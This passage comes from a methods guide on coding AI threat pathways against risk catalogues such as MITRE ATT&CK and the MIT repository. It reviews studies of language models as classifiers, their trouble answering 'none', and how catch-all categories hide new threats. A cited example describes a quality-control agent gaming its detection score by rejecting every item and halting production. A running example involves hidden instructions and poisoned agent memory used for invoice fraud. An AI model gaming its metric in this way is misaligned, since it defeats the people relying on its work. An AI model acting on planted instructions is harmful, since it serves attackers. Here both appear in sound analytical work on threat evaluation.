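Models need the category definitions, even when they seem to understand the names alone. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) reports results for Jev, a general model that is given only the names of the labels, on classification tasks from published papers. Jev scored below the papers' own methods on 34 test sets. On 18 of those, the main cause was a rule that the human annotators had followed but that wasn't in the label's name. Threat mapping has many such rules. For example, a match with a broad heading doesn't count as "partly covered", but a model can't learn that from the label alone.

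The search in step 2 can make known threats look new, because the model can't match a pathway to an entry that the search missed. In the pipeline that Cheng and colleagues built for ATT&CK, a model proposes the candidates, and its proposals included 97.1% of the correct techniques in a sample of 40 reports. If a mapping team's search missed the correct entry for 2.9% of 190 covered pathways, five or six known threats would look new because of the search alone.

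Repeating the request and taking the majority answer reduces only random errors. If a model mislabels pathways as covered or uncovered 20% of the time, at random, the majority of three runs will be wrong about 10% of the time. If it mislabels the same 20% of pathways on every run, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to count the runs' votes by result or by matched entry. Three runs might all code the invoice fraud as "covered" but match it to three different entries. No entry would then have a majority, so a program that counts votes by entry would record "none". It is better to count by result first and send a case like this to a person, since three different matches are probably all weak.

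### The AI Incident Tracker pilot

The AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, which sent two requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The first produced a summary and assigned the MIT domain, subdomain and causal categories. The second had the model rate the severity of the harm from structured information alone, because commentary in the news reports had led to mistakes. The tool stored a short justification for each decision. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

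MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) followed with a more careful comparison. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents by harm severity, risk level under the EU AI Act, and the causal, domain and subdomain taxonomies. They then resolved their differences and agreed on one label for each rating. Eight models classified the same incidents using the same instructions.

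The reviewers often disagreed with each other, with a weighted kappa of only 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for EU risk level. Several models matched or beat the human figures for severity, domain and cause without changes to the prompt. The models that fell short on subdomains did so by about one incident. EU risk level was much harder, and four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers less often than expected by chance.

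These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The pilot compares the agreement between two separate reviewers with the agreement between a model and the reviewers' final labels, which is an easier test for the model. Suppose each reviewer labels 80% of incidents correctly, their errors are independent, and they never choose the same wrong label. They will then agree on 64% of incidents, so a model that labels 70% correctly would beat the "human baseline" despite being worse than either reviewer.

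Ten incidents are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. A model that gets eight of them right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. With one label per incident, they can test at most ten of the 24 subdomains.

To improve the EU ratings, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the reviewers, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy. But the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for other incidents. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

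The pilot also measured how often each model gave the same rating over three runs. The averages ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. An evaluator using a model like Haiku 4.5 could get a noticeably different coverage figure just by running it again.

### The AI Model Risk Catalog

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used a model on a much larger scale in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected about 460,000 model cards, which describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Most cards had no section on risks, and most of the risk sections were copies. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to extract risks from the remaining sections, and had 2,863 risks after removing duplicates.

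GPT-4o then sorted the risks into the seven MIT domains. It received the definitions and classified each risk three times, and the team kept only categories that appeared at least twice. There are three figures for its accuracy:

- It agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks.
- On the MIT repository's own records, it chose the same domain as the MIT coders 83% of the time.
- When the team reviewed the whole catalogue by hand, it judged fewer than 1% of the classifications to be wrong.

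The last figure probably measures something different from the first two, which would explain why they look inconsistent. A reviewer who is shown a label only has to decide whether it is defensible, and the MIT domains overlap enough that several labels are often defensible for the same record. For example, GPT-4o put a record about anonymous people accumulating resources online under malicious actors, while the MIT coders had put it under AI system safety. The first two figures are a better guide to whether a person would have chosen the same category.

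Rao and colleagues used the categories to compare the risks developers write about, the risks researchers write about and recorded incidents. Bias and toxicity made up over 44% of developers' risk mentions but 27% of incidents. Malicious use made up 4% of developers' mentions, 17% of the risks in the MIT repository and over 22% of incidents. Researchers paid far more attention to socioeconomic and environmental harm, which made up 18% of their risks and 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues don't consider that attention misplaced, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news.

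Part of the difference between researchers and incidents could come from the coding, because people labeled the repository's records while GPT-4o classified the incidents. In the accuracy test, GPT-4o put 32 repository records under malicious use that the MIT coders had filed elsewhere. If the test covered all 967 records then in the repository, that is about 3 percentage points, compared with a gap of about 5 between researchers and incidents. Errors in the other direction would offset some of it. The much larger gap between developers and incidents is less likely to come from the coding, because GPT-4o coded both. An evaluator comparing two discovery methods should use the same coder for both.

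### Coding attack techniques

Scores for ATT&CK techniques vary widely. Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models on their 2,076 sentences, with all 211 technique names in the prompt. DeepSeek-V2.5 scored highest, with a micro-F1 of 0.22 (calculated by pooling the decisions on all sentences). It found 23% of the techniques the annotators had labelled, and 21% of the techniques it named were correct. Changing the prompt or the randomness setting made little difference.

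Retrieval helped more. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.32 when it also received the five most relevant passages from ATT&CK's documentation. In *TECHNIQUERAG* (Lekssays, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was tested on passages, most of which contained several techniques, and its score rose from 0.26 to 0.51 when it was given similar passages with their correct labels.

Cheng and colleagues' pipeline splits a report into single actions, finds the sentences that support each one and proposes several techniques. In a separate step, a model checks each proposal against those sentences and the official ATT&CK definition, and gives it a confidence score from 0 to 1. The pipeline keeps proposals that score at least 0.7. With GPT-4o, it reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for a single prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Without the check, the share of correct matches fell from 82% to 56%.

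The benefit depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 0.65 to 0.71, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.68 to 0.62. Gemini had approved 38.5% of the proposals, compared with 25.3% for Sonnet. Raising Gemini's threshold to 0.85 increased its score to 0.71, so a threshold that works for one model may not work for another.

Many of these models are old. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2.5 all date from 2024. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It tested 29 methods on 90 reports about three major attacks. The best F1 was 79% for one attack and 55% for another, but the only generative language model it used was the smallest Llama 3.1.

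In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) ran malware in a sandbox, a sealed test computer that records what a program does, and asked three newer models to name the ATT&CK techniques in the resulting reports. They adjusted the prompts on four reports, then scored the models once on 45 others. Each model ran three times, and a technique counted if the model named it in at least two runs.

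| Model | Correct techniques | Wrong techniques | Missed techniques | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 227 | 161 | 27 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 102 | 53 | 0.72 |
| GLM 5.2 | 186 | 74 | 68 | 0.72 |

The models have almost identical F1 scores but would perform very differently in a novelty check. Opus 4.8 missed the fewest techniques but named more than twice as many wrong ones as GLM 5.2. False matches hide new threats, so a team looking for overlooked dangers might prefer GLM 5.2. A buyer worried about false claims of novelty might choose Opus 4.8 because it misses fewer known techniques.

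The table below lists the main results, but the tasks differ too much for the scores to show how fast models are improving.

| Study | Model | Text coded | F1 from a prompt alone | F1 with retrieval or checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Best of seven open models | Single sentences | 0.22 | 0.32 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Lekssays and colleagues | GPT-4o | Short passages | 0.26 | 0.51 |
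| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-4o | Whole reports | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole reports | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Vasan and colleagues | Three 2026 models | Malware records | 0.71–0.72 | Not tested |

### Why seven categories are easier than 211 techniques

A model guessing at random would choose the right MIT domain about 14% of the time and the right ATT&CK technique about 0.5% of the time. This difference in chance accuracy accounts for only part of the difference between 83% and 0.22.

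GPT-4o's task was to choose the one correct domain for each risk. The models in the study by Ryan and colleagues had to decide how many techniques a sentence contained, if any. Of all the sentences, 38% contained none, and 40% of the rest contained two or more. The models' scores fell both when they missed a technique and when they added a wrong one.

Detailed entries can also be very similar to one another. ATT&CK separates Develop Capabilities, in which attackers build their own tools, from Obtain Capabilities, in which they buy, steal or download them. A model sorting by domain would not have to tell these two techniques apart, because both would fall in the same broad category. Haque and colleagues found that, for one attack, a third of the best method's false matches involved techniques with very similar descriptions.

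Scores also depend on how much text is scored at a time. If a report mentions a technique five times, a model scored on the whole report needs to recognise it only once, while a model scored on sentences has to find it every time. Published scores for several older tools range from 0.79 to 0.97, which Ryan and colleagues attribute to easier conditions such as scoring by report and including only the 50 most common techniques.

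Coding proposed pathways is closer to the harder task because the pathways are short, they may match several entries or none, and a novelty check requires identifying the specific entry. An evaluator shouldn't use an accuracy figure for coding into seven domains to defend a claim that a pathway is missing from ATLAS.

### Getting a model to answer "none"

Suppose 190 of 200 pathways are covered, and a model finds a plausible match for every pathway. If all 190 covered pathways get the right match, its accuracy is 95%, but it has missed all 10 new ones. It would score 100% on a test set of only covered pathways.

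Neither MIT-based study shows how often a model would correctly classify an item as fitting no category. The Incident Tracker pilot required models to choose a category, and every repository record that GPT-4o classified already had a domain.

Evidence from other subjects suggests that models have difficulty rejecting all the listed options when none fits. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that reasoned correctly to an answer that wasn't among the choices, then kept recalculating until they reached one that was, instead of choosing "None of the above" or "Something else". This happened in about 29% of one Gemma model's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of one Llama model's.

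Sorting people's stated reasons for taking part in a survey is a closer parallel to threat mapping. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on this task, using 5,072 answers and 22 categories. The models did very well on obvious reasons such as money, with F1 around 0.9. On "other", "no reason" and a third leftover category, F1 was between 0.02 and 0.3, and the models used "other" much less often than the human coders. Agreement between two runs of the same model was above 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a majority vote across runs would have preserved almost all of these errors.

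The prompt was partly responsible, because it told the models to make their best guess even when the choice was hard. Training GPT-4o on about 4,000 human-coded answers raised its average F1 across categories from 0.71 to 0.87, mostly because it handled the leftover categories better. Removing an instruction to guess is more practical for most mapping teams, since few will have thousands of coded pathways to train on.

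These models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at rejecting every option. The malware results give some reason for caution, since 28% to 41% of the techniques that the three 2026 models named were wrong. Vasan and colleagues found that the models usually had knowledge of the techniques but misjudged whether a report contained enough evidence for them.

A pipeline's design can make it easier or impossible for the model to answer "none". Lekssays and colleagues restrict their final model to techniques that the search has returned, which prevents invented answers but leaves it no way to reject them all. Cheng and colleagues use a separate check in which the model judges one candidate at a time. This suits a novelty check better because the model never has to choose "none" over a list of attractive alternatives. A pathway counts as uncovered if every candidate fails.

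The confidence threshold affects how many pathways are left without a matching technique. In the GPT-4o tests, thresholds up to 0.525 kept more than 98% of the correct techniques, but roughly a third of the accepted matches were wrong. Above 0.75, fewer than 10% were wrong, but the pipeline rejected more correct techniques. A high threshold is the better starting point for a team looking for overlooked dangers, although it leaves more pathways unmatched.

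### When the same model generates and codes

If the same model writes and codes the pathways, one weakness can affect both stages. Suppose a model describes the invoice fraud without mentioning that the checking agent uses the poisoned memory, because it treats that detail as unimportant. When it codes the pathway, it will find entries for hidden instructions and false records and report a full match. A person who read the original idea might have noticed the omission.

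A model may also make the opposite error by inventing an unusual name for a known attack, searching the catalogue for that name, finding nothing and reporting the attack as new. A second coder using different search terms could have found the entry.

Using a model from another company should help, but its errors may not be independent. In the malware test, human analysts had labelled masquerading (making something malicious look legitimate) in 21 of the 45 reports, and all three models missed it. If Opus 4.8 missed it in all 21, masquerading accounts for 21 of its 27 misses. For ten other techniques, every model both missed real cases and reported cases that weren't there.

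Agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A team that uses models to generate pathways should have people write the core sentences and recode a random sample of the pathways. The sample should include some that all the models coded as covered. But recoding can't reveal threats that the generating model did not generate in the first place.

### Planted pathways and removed categories

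The known-answer test for human coders, which plants reworded catalogue entries among the real pathways, also works for models. A model can code each planted pathway twice, once against the full baseline and once after the team has removed the matching entry. With 60 planted pathways, the results might look like this:

| Model's answer | Entry present | Entry removed |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a match | 54 | 21 |
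| "None" | 6 | 39 |

The model correctly finds a match for 90% of the pathways when the entry is present. When the entry is removed, it correctly answers "none" for only 65% of the 60 pathways, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 77%. Both runs are necessary because a model could score perfectly on the second by always answering "none", or on the first by never doing so.

Only some entries are suitable for removal. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) treats an exam question as suitable for "none of the above" if it has a definite answer, such as the sum of 2 and 2, so that removing the right option leaves no acceptable one. ATT&CK techniques often don't meet this condition, because a more general technique still covers the behaviour after the right one is removed.

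A model may return a technique that has been deleted from the list, because the technique is still in its training data. Human coders mostly don't have this problem. The program should reject any answer that isn't on the list and count these cases separately, since they show that the model is relying on its training data instead of the baseline.

A model can't have memorised catalogue entries published after it was trained. A team could therefore turn the nine enterprise techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in ATT&CK v20 into pathways and code them against v19, using a model trained before the release. Nine is too few for a reliable percentage, and researchers had already written about some of these attacks.

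To test for larger gaps, the team could delete a whole category, such as multi-agent risks, from the list of MIT subdomains and ask the model to classify the records that the MIT coders had filed there. The test should also include records from other subdomains, to catch a model that answers "none" too often. If the model puts most of the multi-agent records under another heading, it would probably put a new kind of threat under an existing heading too.

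Rao and colleagues sorted their 2,863 risks using both the MIT taxonomy and an older DeepMind taxonomy that has no category for system failures. Under the MIT taxonomy, 44% of the risks concerned discrimination and toxicity, and 37% concerned system safety and failures. Under the older one, risks that fitted no category were put under representation and toxicity, which raised that category's share to more than 62%. Anyone who saw only the second result would have thought developers were even more preoccupied with bias, without knowing that the taxonomy had no place for ordinary malfunctions.

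A planted test can also include partial matches. The team could keep the entries for hidden instructions and remove those for poisoned memory, then see whether the model reports the invoice fraud as partly covered and names the missing part. This is worth testing separately, because a model may reject an unrelated list but still accept an entry as a full match when it describes only half of a pathway.

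At the error rates in the table, a model coding 200 pathways, 10 of them new, would on average put six or seven of the new ones in the remainder, along with 19 known ones. It would miss the other three or four new ones. The team can raise the threshold or rewrite the prompt to catch more new pathways, but it then needs a second set of planted pathways to measure the result, because it will have fitted the changes to the first set.

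## How existing categories hide pathways that do not fit

A coder can follow the codebook carefully and still mark a new pathway as covered because it plausibly fits somewhere in the taxonomy. This can happen in four ways: a category is broad enough to include the pathway, the coder splits the pathway into steps and loses the combination that made it new, the taxonomy lacks the dimension on which the pathway differs, or the discovery team worked from the same categories and so produced only pathways that fit them.

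One example can illustrate all four. A city's bridge inspectors use an AI system that drafts reports from photographs. The inspectors check and sign the drafts, and over several years they get worse at spotting cracks because they rarely look for them unaided. When both the system and the inspector miss a crack, the signed report records sound concrete. The supplier retrains the system on these reports, so it learns to miss similar cracks while the inspectors get worse at catching its mistakes, and eventually a bridge fails. We assume here that no catalogue describes this loop.

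### Catch-all categories

The bridge pathway fits the MIT domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations" because the system fails to recognise cracks. A chatbot that gets a date wrong fits the same domain. A coder who records only the domain gives both cases the same code, and readers of the results won't learn that the system and the inspectors were making each other worse.

Every classification needs a way to handle items that don't fit. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star use the term "garbage categories" for categories such as "other", where people put things they don't know what to do with. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, notes that most surveys have at least one, such as "none of the above" or "not applicable", and that things end up there for many different reasons.

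Analysts can tell that something didn't fit when it is filed under "other", but not when it is filed under a broad category with an ordinary name. For example, when Rao and colleagues used the older DeepMind taxonomy, system failures ended up under representation and toxicity.

### Lost combinations and missing dimensions

Splitting the bridge pathway into steps hides what is new about it, as it did with the invoice fraud. The MIT subdomain for overreliance covers the inspectors, and the one for lack of capability or robustness covers the system, but neither covers how the inspectors and the system make each other worse.

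A taxonomy can also lack a way to record what makes a pathway unusual. Under the MIT Causal Taxonomy, coders would probably record the bridge failure as caused by an AI system, unintentional and after deployment. They would give the same three codes to a case where a system misread one photograph on its first day. The two cases differ in how slowly the harm builds up and whether anyone could still catch it, but the taxonomy has no factor for either.

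An evaluator can look for a missing dimension by taking two pathways with identical codes and asking whether the same safeguard would stop both. A second inspector would probably catch the misread photograph but might miss the slow decline, because they would have lost the same skills as everyone else. When pathways with the same codes need such different safeguards, the taxonomy is probably leaving out something important.

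### Discovery that starts from the categories

Suppose a team gives a language model the 24 MIT subdomains and asks for ten pathways in each. If the model follows these instructions, all 240 pathways will fit the taxonomy, so 100% coverage would show only that the model did what the team asked. The bridge pathway might never appear, because a model asked about overreliance will describe inspectors who trust a system too much, and a model asked about robustness will describe a system that misses cracks.

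The problem can also arise when the prompt doesn't list any categories. People who have used a catalogue for years may think in its terms, and a language model was probably trained on it.

### The workplace-agent study

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) studied the risks of AI agents at work and ran into several of these problems on a large scale. They took descriptions of 2,078 computer-based tasks, from 209 jobs in 20 industries, from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations.

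For each task, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote up to five scenarios of what could go wrong, producing 8,356 in total. The prompt described a framework with three layers: what the agent can do, how people interact with it, and its wider effects on organisations and society. The model also labelled each scenario by severity and by whether the agent assisted a worker (augmentation) or replaced one (automation).

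Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios about their own job, averaging 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rated all 8,356 scenarios and averaged 4.81 for plausibility and 1.80 for originality. La Malfa and colleagues think the model probably recognised patterns from its training data. If so, people had already written about some of the risks that workers found fairly original, which is a good reason to check novelty against catalogues instead of asking for opinions.

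The mapping started from an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks with 12 categories and 48 sub-categories:

1. GPT-4o mini matched each scenario to the closest category or sub-category, or marked it as unmatched if none was suitable.
2. The team added 222 workplace incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a study that tested live agents, and matched these by hand.
3. They looked for recurring themes among the unmatched scenarios.
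4. They reviewed each theme by hand. If it belonged in an existing category they added a sub-category, and otherwise they created a new category.

The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 sub-categories. It covers every scenario because the team built it to fit them.

GPT-4o mini both wrote the scenarios and classified them as fitting existing categories or not, so its matching decisions determined which scenarios the team searched for new themes. The article gives no count of the unmatched scenarios. If the model accepted loose matches, some new kinds of risk may still be classified under existing categories.

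The clearest sign of a blind spot is the category Geopolitical and Security Risks, which contains none of the 8,356 generated scenarios. The team created it only because of the real incidents. If they had used the generated scenarios alone, their taxonomy would have covered every scenario, and they would have had no hint that anything was missing.

This example shows that a fixed starting point limits what a method finds, though it isn't a pure case of categories shaping discovery, because the prompt contained a framework and a job task rather than the old taxonomy's categories. The prompt covered effects on society but always started from one person's task, and few office tasks lead naturally to geopolitics. La Malfa and colleagues give a similar explanation for why Societal Functioning Risks made up only 0.4% of the scenarios, although seven of the ten frameworks they examined cover these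 risks fully.

The augmentation and automation labels add a dimension that separates scenarios with the same category name. The largest category, Erroneous Actions, holds 31% of the scenarios. In 69% of these, the agent was assisting a worker, who might act on its mistake (augmentation), and in the rest it was working alone (automation). A company might handle the first group by making it easier for workers to question the agent's advice, but that would not help with the second, which needs automatic limits on what the agent can do. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that even this distinction is a simplification, because many real deployments mix the two.

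### The comparison with ten frameworks

The team then looked for each of their 15 categories in ten published frameworks, including MIT's, and recorded a full match, a partial match or no match. The table gives the number of full matches for eight of the categories.

| Category | Frameworks with a full match, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Discriminatory Outcomes | 9 |
| Physical Risks | 7 |
| Societal Functioning Risks | 7 |
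| Psychological and Social Risks | 6 |
| Erroneous Actions | 2 |
| Manipulative Behaviour | 2 |
| Operational Failures | 0 |
| Strategic Failures | 0 |

Operational Failures and Strategic Failures were the only two categories without a full match in any of the ten frameworks. Eight frameworks had nothing on operational failures, and the other two had a partial match. Seven had nothing on strategic failures, and the other three had a partial match.

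This comparison of headings shows where coders would have trouble classifying operational failures. In one of La Malfa and colleagues' examples, a quality-control agent labels every item defective to maximise its detection score, which halts production. A coder using most of these frameworks would have to file that under a heading about something else. Because the comparison covers only headings, it doesn't show that operational failures are a new kind of threat. Companies already lose work to software faults, and some of the MIT repository's individual records may describe operational failures.

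The team also checked only whether other frameworks cover their categories, not the reverse. Privacy and AI welfare, for example, each have a subdomain in the MIT repository, but neither appears in the names of the team's 15 categories. A sub-category may cover them, but only the reverse comparison would test this systematically.

### The test with 26 workers

Finally, 26 workers each classified five scenarios using three taxonomies: the new one, the generative AI taxonomy it grew out of, and the MIT Domain Taxonomy. This gave 130 classifications per taxonomy. Some scenarios were generated, and others were real incidents that the team had not used to build the new taxonomy. The workers saw the taxonomies in random order under neutral names and could answer "no good fit".

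Workers apparently almost never answered "no good fit". The success rate was 97.7% for the new taxonomy, 96.2% for the generative AI taxonomy and 96.9% for MIT's. If success means choosing any category, workers gave that answer only three to five times in 130 for each taxonomy. Yet 52% of the MIT classifications, or about 68, fell in the single domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations, which La Malfa and colleagues call a catch-all. They left the MIT taxonomy out of their direct comparison because they thought the catch-all made the taxonomy look easy to use even though its categories didn't match the risks well.

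Some workers were less satisfied with the MIT taxonomy than the 97% figure suggests. One family doctor, commenting on a case about the wrong medication, felt that the taxonomy emphasised the technical failure instead of the risk to patients. A "none" option won't catch this kind of misfit, because the doctor could still find a defensible category, even though it left out what mattered most to a doctor.

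The 52% doesn't prove that the MIT taxonomy failed, though, because the scenarios were about AI agents going wrong and this domain covers AI systems going wrong. In the full set of generated scenarios, Erroneous Actions and Defective Outputs make up 39%, and Operational Failures brings the total to 47%. If the test scenarios had a similar mix, a careful coder could have put nearly half of them in this domain. The new taxonomy is also lopsided, with 52% of the generated scenarios in two of its 15 categories. But even if all 68 classifications were correct, a domain that applies to half the list does little to show which pathways are new.

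The 52% counts only MIT domains. Sorting the cases by subdomain might have separated them, but it might also have put most of them in one subdomain. An agent that misreads a contract and one that recommends the wrong medicine both fit the subdomain "Lack of capability or robustness", while the new taxonomy has separate sub-categories for wrong interpretations and wrong recommendations.

La Malfa and colleagues were also testing their own taxonomy, on scenarios from the same kinds of source they had used to build it. Neutral names couldn't remove that advantage, and the new taxonomy's lead was still small. Workers rated it 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use and the generative AI taxonomy 5.46. They preferred the new one in 54 comparisons and the older one in 30, with 46 ties. The reported 64% preference excludes ties, and including them lowers it to 42%. The main significance test also treats the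 130 ratings as independent, although they came from only 26 people.

### Fault trees with missing branches

Psychologists have measured how poorly people notice what a list leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes their experiments, first published in 1978, which used a fault tree for a car that wouldn't start. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes.

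Students estimated how many of every 100 such failures were due to each cause on the diagram. One group saw six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams missing three of the six causes. The instructions told everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First shortened tree (29 people) | Second shortened tree (26 people) |
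|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

If people had noticed the missing causes, they would have moved those causes' share into "all other problems", raising that branch from 7.8% to 46.8% in the first shortened tree. It rose only to 14%. Most of the missing causes' share went to the causes still listed, especially the battery and the fuel system.

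Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the first shortened tree put 21.5% under "all other problems", but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The figures suggest the mechanics did slightly better than that, moving about 41% of the missing share to "other" compared with the students' 16%, but the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people.

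A discovery team working through a taxonomy's headings is like someone given a shortened tree. An "other" box at the end may not remind the team of the missing categories. The parallel isn't exact, because the participants estimated how often known causes occur, while a coder decides whether a definition fits.

### Why people overlook the missing branches

Slovic and colleagues' explanation was that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and they don't think of causes that aren't on the page.

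Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation alongside two others. One was that people were unsure which causes belonged to which branch, and the other was that they expected any credible tree to include the important causes already. The experiment supported the original explanation. Ambiguity added to the problem when the designers couldn't make the branches clear, but credibility explained none of it.

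In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen argue that the earlier explanations can't fully account for the effect. They suggest that people start by giving every listed option an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little. "All other problems" would start at 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, so removing branches would raise its probability, but by much less than it should. In their studies, people who knew more about a subject showed less of this bias, though even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

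The wording of a question can change how many possible answers people consider. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week seems to allow two answers, while asking for the chance that the hottest day will be Sunday seems to allow seven. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated several earlier experiments on this effect with 603 Americans. Most of the findings held up, but the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for the effect in one set of questions or in an experiment where people chose between a safer and a riskier option.

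The explanations point to different remedies for threat mapping. If people forget what isn't listed, having them describe threats before they see the list should help. If they are unsure where threats belong, better definitions should help. But people may instead tend to spread their answers across whatever options they have. In that case, a taxonomy with 15 categories will produce a more even spread than one with seven, whether or not its categories fit better, so an even spread is poor evidence of a good taxonomy.

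### The case for using categories in discovery

Hiding the categories from a discovery team can lead it to miss threats that a list would have brought to mind. Security engineers, for example, might never think about job losses or environmental harm unless they saw those headings.

The fault-tree experiments offer some support for this. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree judged a car less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full tree. The extra branches had apparently reminded people of real causes. This evidence is indirect because participants judged likelihood and did not list new causes. The full tree also contained the right answers, and a taxonomy can remind people only of threats that somebody has already put in it.

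The layout of a list affects how much attention each topic gets. The 1978 article *Fault trees* reports that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. Adding more detail to the tree had only small effects. The MIT taxonomy has six subdomains for AI system safety and two for misinformation, so a team that gives each subdomain equal time will spend three times as long on AI system safety as on misinformation, even if it has no reason to think AI system safety is three times as important.

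La Malfa and colleagues gave their model a framework partly to stop it from producing generic scenarios. That may have worked, but they did not report a run without the framework, so we can't tell from the study which scenarios the framework helped the model find or which it kept out.

### Discovery in two rounds, with separate coders

A team can get the benefit of categories without letting them shape everything. It first collects pathways without showing anyone the taxonomy and saves that list. It then shows the categories and asks what is missing. Each pathway keeps a label for its round, which the coders don't see. The results might look like this:

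| Round | Pathways | Uncovered | Share uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without categories | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| With categories | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Both | 200 | 22 | 11% |

The combined 11% depends on how many pathways each round produced, so the evaluator should report the rounds separately. The second round was still worthwhile if some of its 76 covered pathways fell under headings that the first round missed.

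Different people should do the discovery and the coding. Someone who will later code a pathway may describe it in the catalogue's terms from the start, because that makes the coding easier. If a language model does both jobs, the team should at least use separate sessions and keep the taxonomy out of the discovery session. The team should also add some pathways from another source, such as real incidents. If any of these fall into a category that none of the generated pathways did, as happened with geopolitical risks in the workplace study, the discovery method is missing some pathways.

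### Describing pathways before coding them

The coders can begin with the one-sentence core of each pathway and add a note on what seems unusual about it. They then sort the pathways into their own groups before opening the taxonomy. For the bridge pathway, a coder might write that the system and its inspectors make each other worse. That note stays in the file even if the final code is just "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

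Suppose a coder sorts 40 pathways into nine piles, and six of the piles fall under the same MIT domain. The coder can then ask what distinguished those six. The difference may be trivial, such as the industry, or it may be a dimension that the taxonomy lacks.

### Rating the fit

Choosing a category and judging how well it fits are separate decisions, so coders should record both. After choosing, they can rate from 1 to 5 how well the category's definition explains the way the harm happens.

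Ratings like these could have helped settle the argument over the 52%. If the 68 classifications in the MIT domain had an average fit of 4.2, the domain would probably be the right place for them. If they averaged 2.3 while the other domains averaged 4.1, it would look much more like a catch-all. La Malfa and colleagues asked workers how easy each taxonomy was to use, but ease of use doesn't measure fit, because a catch-all is also very easy to use.

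Coders may also rate fit too generously, particularly for categories they chose themselves. The team can test for this by having other people do the rating and including ten pathways deliberately placed in the wrong category. If the raters also give those a 4, the ratings are not a usable measure of fit.

### Looking inside the largest category

A category may be large because it is a catch-all or just because it covers a common type of threat. To tell which, the evaluator can take 30 random pathways from it, remove their codes, and ask someone who doesn't know the taxonomy to group them by how the harm happens. Two or three groups would suggest a coherent category, while a dozen would suggest a catch-all. The same person should also sort 30 pathways from a smaller category for comparison, because some people make more groups than others whatever they are sorting.

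When a category holds thousands of pathways, software can help choose what to read. La Malfa and colleagues compared their category definitions using a language model that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The average similarity was 0.24, which they took as a sign that the categories are distinct. Comparing definitions can't reveal a catch-all category, though, because it doesn't examine what coders have put in each one.

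An evaluator can apply the same method to the pathways themselves, starting with the category whose contents are least alike. Comparing the core sentences is better than comparing the full descriptions, which may lead the software to rate two pathways as very different only because one is set in a hospital and the other in a bank.

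## What to do with the pathways left uncovered

A gap in the catalogue is only one possible reason for an uncovered pathway.

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | The pathway says "skill" where the catalogue says "agent tool" | Search the full text again |
| Outside the baseline's scope | An essay-marking model penalises dialect, and the baseline is ATLAS alone | Check a catalogue that includes such harms |
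| Finer detail than the baseline holds | A cloned voice asks tenants for a deposit, and the entry describes cloned voices asking for money | Ask whether the detail changes how the harm happens |
| Too vague | "AI weakens trust in science" | Return it for rewriting |
| Real absence | An attacker corrupts an agent's memory by a method that no entry describes | Keep it |

### Sorting the remainder

Suppose coders leave 40 of 200 pathways uncovered. An analyst can sort them in four steps:

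1. Return the vague pathways to the discovery team, which can rewrite them while the analyst works on the rest.
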